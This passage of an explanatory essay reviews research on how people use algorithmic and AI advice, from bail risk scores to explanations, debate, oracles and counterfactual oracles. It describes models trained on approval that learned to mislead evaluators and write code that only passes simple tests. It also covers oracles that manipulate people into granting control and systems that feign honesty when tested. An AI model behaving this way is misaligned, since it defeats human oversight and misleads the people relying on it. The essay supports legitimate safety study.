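The best judges seem to have made good use of information the algorithm lacked. They overruled it about as often as other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that imitated the judges' decisions using only the facts available to the risk score. The best judges made better decisions than their imitation, which suggests that the extra information helped them. The other judges made worse decisions than theirs, so what they added was mostly noise.

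In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the weaker judges said they gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent crime while awaiting trial.

Private information therefore justifies discretion for some judges but not for most. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that people are usually wrong about when to depart from an algorithm's advice, and that requiring human oversight is unlikely to protect the public. The results for the 90% of judges support this view, with the 10% as an exception. Giving discretion only to the better judges would be hard, though. Performance in the first half of a judge's cases did predict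 performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise, but the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify the better ones reliably. This was despite an average of about 600 cases per judge, far more than most advisers or officials could collect.

An official may also have legitimate aims that the score leaves out. In the early 2000s, Virginia began scoring nonviolent offenders for risk and recommending that judges keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. Judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations, though offenders who scored just low enough to get one were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that using the score reduced reoffending.

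Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so they get high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac compared what happened to defendants under 23, relative to older ones, with a simulation in which judges always followed the score:

| Change for young defendants relative to older ones | What happened | If judges had always followed the score |
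|---|---|---|
| Probability of going to jail or prison | up 4 percentage points | up 15 percentage points |
| Length of sentence | up 12% | up 53% |

The difference between the columns is under-reliance if only reoffending counts, but a judge who thinks a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old would consider it just. Stevenson and Doleac also conclude, in the 2024 version of their paper, that judges departed from the score in systematic ways that suggest they had objectives besides reducing reoffending. They argue that earlier studies may therefore have overestimated how often judges make mistakes, including at bail.

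The results from the mid-Atlantic city give a partial answer. By law, bail judges there may consider only the risk of misconduct, while sentencing judges may also consider blame. Angelova and colleagues found similar results within groups of defendants of similar age, race, education and severity of charge. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, in case judges cared mainly about serious crimes, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The more accurate judges also tended to be racially fairer, so the less accurate ones were not giving up accuracy for fairness. Other aims are therefore a poor defense of most overrides in the bail court, though they are a good defense of many in Virginia.

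Finally, an official may owe the public a reason for a decision. A defendant who goes to jail can fairly expect someone to explain why and to listen to an objection, and a score alone explains little. This argument concerns how officials decide, so evidence about accuracy cannot refute it. But it applies only if officials give reasons and listen. In the bail court, judges generally decided before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. The score added up points for a list of factors that the judges could look up, so a judge could have explained it to a defendant more easily than a hunch.

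### Following advice that fits expectations

Officials who are free to choose may also accept advice mainly when it confirms what they already think. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this by asking people to make decisions about teachers. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, and other evidence that contradicted it. In the first experiment, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

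The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. This pattern did not appear in a third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, which took place shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the country's childcare benefits system. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to bias. Civil servants may also have been less prone to it from the start.

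Judges' decisions show a similar pattern outside the laboratory. In Virginia, judges were more often lenient toward white defendants with high scores than toward Black defendants with the same scores. In Kentucky, the recommendation against money bail helped Black defendants less than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants responded to it less. Albright suggests that these judges expected the recommendation to give them less protection from political criticism, so the gap need not come from stereotypes about individual defendants. Even when an algorithm treats two people identically, the official who reads its advice may treat them differently.

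### Cadets and AI advice

Most of these scores are simple formulas, and there is less evidence about how officials treat newer AI systems. Some researchers have turned to simulation. *A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge* examines how heavy workloads and the timing of advice might reduce review of welfare decisions to a formality, but the simulated officials are language models, so the study cannot show how people would behave.

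*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. In May 2025, the cadets tried to identify military targets, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The public had done the same task earlier. The cadets were less prone to distorted judgment, and their trust in the algorithm came closer to what it deserved.

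Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training, which includes making decisions with AI, may explain the difference, but they acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets had chosen a military career and volunteered for the study, and they may have differed from the public in other ways. They also had little at stake, since the reward for taking part was bonus points worth 0.1% of a course grade and nobody would have held them responsible for a wrong target.

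## Whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad

Training may have brought the West Point cadets' trust in the algorithm closer to the level it warranted, but most people who get advice from an AI have had no such training. An easier remedy is to have the AI explain each recommendation. An explanation helps people tell good advice from bad only if it increases their acceptance of right advice more than their acceptance of wrong advice.

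Counting correct decisions is not a good enough test. On yes-or-no questions,

change in correct decisions = p × change in right advice followed − (1 − p) × change in wrong advice followed

where p is the share of advice that is right. As in the earlier example of the 100 recommendations, an explanation that makes people follow more advice regardless of quality therefore helps them if the AI is usually right and harms them if it is usually wrong.

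### Answers that people recognize when they see them

Some explanations clearly help people tell good advice from bad. Suppose four people work out the profit of a dealer who buys a car for $6,000, sells it for $7,000, buys it back for $8,000 and sells it again for $9,000. Three say $1,000 and the fourth says $2,000. The fourth can point out that the dealer paid $14,000 and took in $16,000, and the others will probably see at once that this is right.

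The psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis called such answers demonstrable. In a 1986 study of groups solving mathematical problems, they found that one member with the right answer was usually enough to bring the group round. They gave four conditions for this:

1. The members share a system for judging answers, such as arithmetic.
2. They have enough information to solve the problem.
3. The members who are wrong know enough to recognize the right answer when somebody proposes it.
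4. The member who is right has the ability, time and motivation to demonstrate it.

The patient with the painful appendix does not meet the third condition. The scan may contain all the information needed, but she would not recognize a correct reading of it.

People also seem to find it easier to reject a wrong answer than to recognize a right one. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with four people working alone as they looked for a hidden rule. The groups did only as well as the second-best individual at finding correct rules, but as well as the best at avoiding implausible ones. This makes sense because a single counterexample refutes a rule, while a rule that fits every case so far may fail on the next. Similarly, a patient can fault advice that rests on a symptom she doesn't have, but she can't tell that advice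 is right just because it lists her symptoms correctly.

The fourth condition depends on the adviser. Aramovich and Larson (2013) point out in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups* that few researchers have watched groups at work, so it is unclear how far the members who are right demonstrate their solutions, and they may just sound surer. In a laboratory experiment with paid advisers and their clients, reported in *Demonstrability, Difficulty and Persuasion*, Hoffmann, Chesney and colleagues found that advisers persuaded more when they could demonstrate their solution and less when the problem was hard. Advisers had a financial reason to argue equally hard for every solution, but those who lacked confidence failed to, and their hesitation gave clients a useful hint. Clients lose that hint when a language model argues as fluently for a wrong answer as for a right one, as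 GPT-4.5 did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

People who receive advice may also have reasons not to recognize a right answer. Nate Meikle, who studies demonstrability in teams at the University of Kansas, gives the example of an employee who cares more about pleasing the boss than about being right (quoted in Niccum, 2022).

No demonstration can settle a question of judgment. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Three AI advisers answered each dilemma, and the researchers tailored the answers to the participant's values, as measured by a questionnaire. One adviser recommended the option those values favored and gave reasons the participant would share. Another recommended the same option for different reasons. The third appealed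 to the participant's own values but recommended the opposite.

Participants most often wanted to consult the third adviser (40% of choices). Whether an adviser cared about the same things apparently mattered more to them than whether the adviser agreed with them, although the questionnaire may not have correctly identified what some of them wanted to do. When they considered the same advisers for new tasks, about 13 percentage points of their choices shifted from the third adviser to the one who also agreed with them. Only 12% wanted to consult none of the three, but 38% wanted none of them to act on their behalf. In such cases, reasons help people choose an adviser, but there is no right answer to show whether they chose well.

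### Explanations that do not let people check

Most advice from AI systems concerns questions that have a right answer, and researchers hoped that explanations would help people recognize it. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people do tasks, such as judging whether a review was positive, with help from an AI that was about as good at them as the people were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

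Two years later, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found cases where explanations did help. Their participants had to find the exit of a maze with an AI's help. Solving a large maze is hard, but anyone can trace a route the AI has highlighted and see whether it runs into a wall. People followed fewer wrong answers when the explanation made checking much easier than solving the maze themselves, and also when they stood to earn more by being right. They seemed to weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain from it.

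Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued that few tasks are like the maze, where the explanation lets a person check the answer. In most experiments, the explanation shows which facts most influenced the AI's answer, but a person who knows this still cannot tell whether the answer is right.

Judging the price of a used car is a task of this more common kind. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. Everyone saw photographs, technical details and a verdict from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. The researchers chose the cars so that the verdict was right for 75% of them, according to three car experts. Some participants also saw two partial verdicts from the model, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the details. Some saw written explanations instead,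 and some saw both the partial verdicts and the explanations.

| What participants saw besides the overall verdict | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% | 56.2% | 61.8% |
| Partial verdicts | 72.1% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Explanation | 71.8% | 60.0% | 63.9% |
| Partial verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 66.9% |

Participants who saw everything made about 5 percentage points more correct decisions than those who saw only the verdict. But they were hardly any better at telling right advice from wrong. They followed right advice 9.6 points more often and wrong advice 8.4 points more often, overriding wrong advice 35.4% of the time instead of 43.8%. Since the AI was right three times out of four, following its advice more often, whether right or wrong, accounts for about 4.6 of the 5 points. With an AI that was right less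 than about 47% of the time, the same changes would have led to worse decisions.

Every group would have done better by always following the AI, which was right on 75% of the decisions. When participants overrode the AI, they were right only about a third of the time.

The partial verdicts worked mainly by creating an impression of agreement. When the two agreed, showing them made people follow right advice more often (80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%) and override wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). When the two disagreed, showing them had no effect. Yet Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often in both cases. Participants treated the partial verdicts as two independent opinions, although both came from the same model.

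Explanations did slightly better. Across all the groups, they raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The rate at which people overrode wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, but that drop could be chance. The difference between the two effects could also be chance, so the experiment does not show that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Participants also never found out which verdicts were right. If they had, they might have learned that the AI's agreement with itself meant little.

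### Explanations for lay people and for doctors

People who know more about a subject should be better at judging an explanation, because they can compare it with what they already know. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this with skin diseases. They first asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each participant judged 12 photographs with and without an AI that classified 10 of them correctly. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, some saw similar photographs with the same diagnosis, and some read an explanation by a language model.

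| Explanation | Change in accuracy when AI was right | Change when AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation looks best in the last column, but it fails the test. Compared with a bare prediction, it made people 4.8 points more likely to accept right advice and 6.5 points more likely to accept wrong advice. The overall gain again came from an AI that was usually right. If the AI had been right less than about 58% of the time and people had responded in the same way, they would have done better without the written explanation. (The losses in the table are larger than the gains partly because people were right about 70% of the time on their own, so the AI could mislead more of them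 than it could correct.)

The explanations were hard for a lay person to fault. In one case, the AI mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma, and the language model explained that one half of the mole did not match the other. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, and the mole was somewhat asymmetrical, so the explanation would convince someone who does not know how asymmetrical a harmless mole can be. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague.

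Xu and colleagues then gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph. Wrong advice barely affected the doctors' accuracy, whatever the explanation. But their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so their accuracy had little room to fall. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the research from the lead author's department at Columbia University, may therefore be too generous in describing expertise as a firewall.

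A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is more informative but has a similar weakness. The researchers classed people as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right, and found more such people among the students. But this label also fits someone who sees that the AI is wrong and still cannot name the disease. Expertise probably helps people judge explanations, though this experiment cannot show how much.

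Doctors did best with the prediction alone, which raised the accuracy of their first diagnosis by about 26 points, compared with about 18 for the written explanation, though this difference could be due to chance. The written explanations did make doctors' confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

The experiment also varied whether people made their own diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's. Among doctors shown a prediction with a written explanation, the share who were deferential was 19 points higher when they saw the AI's answer first. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. But the order had no detectable effect on the accuracy of the final answers, for doctors or lay people. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's suggestions first did at least as well as those who answered first. Answering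 first may help people notice when the AI is wrong, but it can also make them keep a wrong answer of their own.

### Radiologists who read the AI's reasoning

An experiment with specialists had a more favorable result. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and a scan. One group worked without AI. The other three saw GPT-4's output as either a diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only a diagnosis.

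The researchers also recorded how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI. The ranges below depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

| Format | AI's accuracy | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first diagnosis) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

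Adding the reasoning to the diagnosis seems to have made radiologists accept more of the right advice but no more of the wrong advice. It therefore passes the test that the explanations of car prices and moles failed. The list of five diseases did badly, perhaps because it looked complete and discouraged radiologists from considering others.

But the groups did not receive equally good advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised its number of correct diagnoses from 15 to 16 out of 20. That one additional correct diagnosis could account for as much as four or five of the 7.2 points. The reasoning had no significant effect when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format. However, this restriction left out many of the cases where AI made the most difference. Another analysis used all the cases and adjusted for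 whether the advice was right, and its results still favored the reasoning.

It is also doubtful that the radiologists improved by checking the steps. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 91% of the time if the reasoning was correct and 94% of the time if it contained mistakes. If they had been checking the steps, the mistakes should have made them more hesitant. They may instead have looked at the scan again and recognized the disease once the AI had named it. That would make the diagnosis demonstrable to them in Laughlin and Ellis's sense, with or without an explanation.

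Other experiments with doctors had mixed results. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with an AI's predictions and 82.7% when they also saw explanations; 34 of them improved and 20 got worse. The dermatologists could have gained that much by agreeing more often with an AI that is usually right. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects.

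### Evidence people can look at for themselves

The explanations of car prices showed how the AI had reached its verdict but told participants nothing new about the car. People may do better with evidence about the case itself. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed an AI's verdicts on eight claims, one of which was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Participants could open two documents the AI had relied on, and then either used the verdict or asked for more research. All of them saw the verdict and the AI's stated certainty, and some also read an explanation of the verdict or of why the AI was more or less certain.

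Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The gap of 37 or 38 points is about three times as large as in the car experiment. The kind of explanation made no detectable difference to it:

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Of the AI's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The documents may be the reason people told good advice from bad so well, but the experiment cannot prove this because every group had them. Participants could also reject advice more easily here than in the car experiment, because they could ask for more research without saying the AI was wrong.

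Convenience probably led more people to check. The documents opened with one click in the same window, and 64% of participants opened both of them for every claim. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, where people had to follow links to outside sources, only 10% to 28% did so. This fits the maze experiments, in which people checked more when checking was easy. But only 55% to 57% of people who had an explanation opened every document, compared with 83% of those without one.

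Participants who trusted the AI more tended to base their decisions on its explanations (a correlation of 0.26), while those who trusted it less tended to use the evidence (−0.29). Both correlations are weak, and they don't show which caused which. Distrust may lead people to check the AI, as one participant described, or people may lose trust when they check and find mistakes.

Superficial features of evidence can also mislead people. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants judged a document's credibility by whether it contained statistics.

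An explanation may not describe how the AI reached its answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find coherent, from faithful ones, which reflect what the model did. If an AI misreads a document, a faithful explanation gives the reader some chance of noticing, while a plausible but unfaithful one can hide the mistake.

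### Training an AI to win approval

To train a language model, companies commonly ask people to compare answers and say which they prefer. They train a second model to predict these preferences, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This rewards right answers when people recognize them, but it also rewards wrong answers that people mistake for right ones.

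Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 50 of them correctly, and evaluators approve 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. They approve 65 answers in total. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that evaluators approve 60% of them, the total rises to 75. The model appears to have improved, but it is right only as often as before and its mistakes are harder to spot.

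In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training just described). People had a few minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about a long text or its solutions to programming problems. After the training, the model was better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programming problems. The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people were likely to run.

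Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. In the terms used earlier, the training raised uptake and lowered discrimination, because the people who supplied the approval could not tell the two apart. The models in that experiment are now old, and companies also train newer ones on tasks where a computer can check the answer. But a computer cannot check advice on careers or health in this way, so it is still tempting to measure the quality of that advice by people's approval. The danger may remain. In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, people accepted far more wrong advice from GPT-5 than from another participant, although the experiment did not test whether training for approval was the cause.

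One response is to reward a model for answers that a weaker checker can verify, as Kirchner and colleagues do in their prover-verifier training. Another is to give the person being advised an adviser for each side of the question.

### Advisers who argue against each other

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, including ones the judge would never have found alone. In the earlier example, the car owner had to work out for herself what a missing photograph of her brake pads meant. A second mechanic who gains by proving the first one wrong will show her the photograph.

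In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had judges choose between two answers to a question about a story the judges could not read. Two language models that could read the story each argued for a different answer and quoted passages in support. Software marked which quotations appeared in the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

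When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate. Wen and colleagues found the opposite. The difference is probably that persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer. A debater who is wrong, unlike a single adviser, has to withstand an opponent who can quote the passage that settles the question.

That advantage depends on the judge being able to verify something. The marked quotations gave judges facts they could rely on without reading the story. Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with language models as judges. Judges made better decisions after a debate than after hearing a single adviser argue for a randomly assigned answer. They also did better with a debate than with no adviser when the debaters had read a text that the judge had not. When everyone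 had the same information, as with mathematics problems, the results of that second comparison were mixed.

Showing people a disagreement is not enough. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which a second AI's dissent made people rely less on the first AI, whether or not the first was right, so any benefit from a debate must come from the arguments or the facts in them. Two copies of the same model may also share a mistake that neither will point out. A patient who listened to two surgeons argue about a thickening on her scan would still need to know how thick a healthy appendix can be. She might be able to decide between them if one showed her a trustworthy table of normal measurements, but otherwise she would have to choose the surgeon who argued better.

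## AI systems that only advise

Several proposals for making powerful AI safe limit it to informing or recommending and leave every action to people. People can then refuse a plan before it starts, just as a patient who cannot judge between two surgeons can still refuse the operation. This lets them stop a harmful plan, provided they recognize it as harmful.

### Oracles, tools and Scientist AI

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined the oracle, an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. An oracle may have goals of its own, so its builders try to confine it. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. One reason, according to *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), is that even a perfectly confined oracle still gives answers, which a skilled enough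 oracle could use to trick or persuade people into giving it more control.

Also in 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that an advisory AI does not need to have goals. His example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow that route, change the settings or ignore it. Under his definitions, quoted in *Tools versus agents*, both a tool and an agent calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but an agent then carries out the action, while a tool summarizes the calculation for a person. If someone asks how to prevent human suffering, a tool might list both killing everyone and curing every disease, and the person would choose to cure disease.

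The choice is easy in that example because the bad plan is obviously bad. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern, repeats Armstrong's objection that a tool's summary might leave out a drawback people would care about, or present it in the most attractive light.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to restrict how an advisory AI learns as well as what it does. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts, one that generates theories to explain data and one that answers questions with probabilities. It would help scientists, check what AI agents propose to do, and help build more capable AI safely. To keep it from steering events through its forecasts, people could ask it what would happen in a world where it did not exist.

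Bengio, Richardson and colleagues worked out the design in more detail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). The AI's training data would record most text as "this person wrote X" instead of X, and the AI would estimate separately whether X is true. It would then treat a passage in which a character begs not to die as evidence about how people write, rather than as a pattern to imitate. Training would never reward a prediction for what happens after somebody reads it. Software around the AI would withhold any answer that seemed too likely to cause harm.

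Under stated assumptions, Bengio and colleagues prove that

probability that training produces a dangerous AI ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous systems among all possible systems that fit the training data equally well, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a thousand. They argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates of risk, which would rarely occur by chance, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such a pattern. Both arguments concern a system that nobody has yet built in full, and the proof gives no values for R or C.

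The result also covers only an AI that develops harmful aims of its own, not mistakes caused by too little data or people who misuse a truthful answer. The AI could show the statements behind an answer, with a probability for each, but a user who cannot judge those statements would still have to trust the answer.

### Why people may prefer AI that acts

Gwern argues that people want results, and that advice is a poor substitute. A driver, for example, would rather arrive than receive good directions. People also slow decisions down. If human review takes half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. In chess, people and programs once played well as teams, but from around 2007 these teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

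Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An AI that can choose which data to examine or which experiment to run learns more from the same effort. An agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as capable as the best tool.

That argument concerns only what an agent can do. Extra options are dangerous if the AI has the wrong aims, so a cautious user might still choose the less capable system. Gwern's case has held up well as a prediction about demand, though. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Bengio acknowledged that people want agents and are building them. He wants companies to use his predictor first as a guardrail that estimates the harm an agent's next action might cause, and later as the basis of a new agent. That agent would use the predictor to estimate how likely each action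 is to achieve the user's goal safely. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise treats Scientist AI as one supervisory part of a larger system with independent verification and operational controls.

### A veto over advice that nobody can check

Even if everyone agreed to use only AI that advises, its safety would depend on what people did with the advice. The difficulty can be put as an argument with five premises:

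1. An adviser adds the most when it recommends something people would not have chosen themselves.
2. People often cannot check such a recommendation before they have to act, because they lack the knowledge behind it.
3. If they follow it anyway, their veto stops only those harmful recommendations that look harmful.
4. If they refuse it, they lose the AI's advantage where that advantage is greatest.
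5. If they insist on advice they can check, they give up some accuracy, time, money or range of advice.

Limiting an AI to giving advice is therefore not enough to make it safe while keeping the full benefit of its superior knowledge.

Suppose a hospital's AI makes 1,000 recommendations, and the doctors would have done the same thing in 900 cases. They can check 60 of the other 100. Of the 40 they cannot check, 38 would help the patient and 2 would do harm. If each harm is about as large as each benefit, the doctors should follow all 40. Their veto then gives patients no protection in those 40 cases, but it is needed in only 2 of them.

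The argument is stronger when one bad recommendation could outweigh all the good ones. This could happen if the AI has aims of its own and saves its deception for a decision that matters, or if an honest mistake would be irreversible. A veto still has some value because people can reject obviously bad plans, and because carrying out a plan through people takes time, during which someone may object. But Gwern points out that the more people trust a tool, the less they check its answers before acting on them.

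Recipients can also do more than follow or refuse advice. For example, a recipient with information of her own can use Dworczak and Smolin's trust region to limit the influence of extreme reports, although she then loses some of an honest adviser's most confident advice.

The second premise is the most open to dispute. Some answers, such as the route through a maze, are much easier to check than to find. The argument would not apply to an AI that gave only such answers, but people would have to do without its advice on everything else.

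### Earning trust, running trials and asking another AI

Instead of checking each recommendation, people might trust an AI that has done well on questions they can check. But as with a forecaster, a good record does not protect them from an AI that behaves well only while the stakes are low. Bengio told Wiblin that current systems are likely to know when they are being tested, so one that seems honest may be pretending.

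A trial lets people see the results of the advice itself. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider an AI that recommends which research project to fund. Nobody can tell from one project's success whether it was the best choice, so they suggest also funding a project picked at random and rewarding the AI for the difference. A single comparison is weak evidence, but a funder could repeat it many times. Trials work best when results arrive quickly and people can undo any harm.

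A second AI could check the first much faster than a person can, but people would then have to trust the second one. The check helps if the second AI is easier to trust, as Bengio intends his predictor to be, and it may also help if the two systems have different aims. Fudenberg and Liang cite a 2025 result by Collina and colleagues that competition among diverse misaligned AIs can serve a person about as well as one aligned AI.

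Systems that share an aim might work together instead. Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss an oracle that can choose only from a short list of answers, because a short message is less likely to manipulate anyone. Suppose people think a five-bit message, which allows 32 answers, is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask two oracles for half the answer each. Each half would be harmless alone, but the two together might manipulate them. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if people can score and shut down one oracle before they consult the next.

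### An adviser that gains nothing from being believed

Much of this suspicion would be unnecessary if the AI had no reason to influence its readers. Training it to win approval gives it one, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Cundy reports in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* that adding a lie detector to the training can produce an honest model, but can also leave 80% of the responses deceptive. The outcome depends heavily on the detector's accuracy.

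Rewarding accuracy instead of approval is not always enough, because a forecast can change what it predicts. In an experiment by Armstrong and O'Rourke, an AI forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies whose customers and investors reacted to the forecasts:

profit after a published forecast = 0.7 × profit without a forecast + 0.6 × forecast

A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earns 7.8 if the AI publishes a forecast of 6. An AI that selects a forecast that will come true once published would publish 10.5, and the company would then earn 10.5. The forecast would be accurate because publishing it raised the profit. An AI that could influence profits this way might also influence elections.

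Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is the counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads:

1. People ask a question whose answer an automatic system will be able to verify, such as a company's profit in three months.
2. The oracle answers without knowing whether anyone will read it.
3. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone. It waits for the real result and scores the oracle with a rule that rewards honest forecasts, as the Brier score does.
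4. The rest of the time, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The oracle can be rewarded only when its answer is hidden, and a hidden answer cannot influence anybody. Its best strategy is therefore to predict what will happen if nobody reads the prediction. In the example, it should answer 6. The AI in the experiment learned to do this, and its error on hidden forecasts fell to zero. Its error on published forecasts did not fall to zero, because publishing them changed the profits.

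The design has significant drawbacks. The oracle can answer only questions that an automatic system can score. If a doctor asks whether a new treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment whenever the answer is hidden, or the oracle isn't rewarded for getting it right. After an answer is hidden, people must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might anticipate this and base its prediction on people reading the second one's answer. The oracle also learns slowly. If the system hides one answer in a hundred, it takes about 100,000 questions to produce 1,000 scores.

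The answers describe what would happen if nobody received them. This is useful for warnings, because city officials who hear that a flood is coming want to know what will happen if they do nothing. It is less useful to an investor who wants to know what a company will earn once everyone has seen the forecast.

The design also depends on an oracle that cannot tamper with the scoring and that pursues the reward it was trained on. Bengio and colleagues warned in their 2025 paper that an AI can learn a different goal that leads to the same behavior during training. Even if the design works, it only removes a motive for manipulation, and readers still cannot tell whether a particular answer is correct.

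### Honest and deceptive chess advisers

Researchers can study this problem safely in chess, where programs already play far better than any person. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes giving a player an expert AI adviser designed to make the player either win or lose. The player would know the probability of getting each kind of adviser but not which kind they had. At first, AI systems would fill every role so that they could learn good strategies over millions of games. People could take the player's role later.

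Miller and colleagues wanted to know when the player would be better off ignoring the adviser. If players had to ignore advisers with a 40% chance of being friendly, that would be worse news for AI safety than if they had to ignore only those below 20%. If the best players followed only advice they could understand, using more powerful oracles might depend mainly on making their advice comprehensible. Games in which the player is already losing would reveal little, because a desperate player has reason to follow even a doubtful adviser.

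They also expected friendly advisers to have trouble, because the best move can look strange to a person and a deceptive adviser can say anything that a friendly one can. A friendly adviser might therefore have to recommend moves that are strong and also look strong.

*Deception Chess* (2023) describes a later, simpler version with human advisers. A player called Alex faced a chess program with help from three stronger players, one who was honest and two who wanted him to lose. Alex won, but afterward he gave one of the liars a 70% chance of being the honest adviser.

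That liar gave mostly good advice because he planned to betray Alex later, but the program played so badly that the game ended before he could. He once made up a danger to talk Alex out of the move that he, the liar, thought was best. Computer analysis later showed that the danger was real, so the lie may have saved the game. The honest adviser recommended a sacrifice that he believed would win easily, but Alex rejected it because it looked suspicious.

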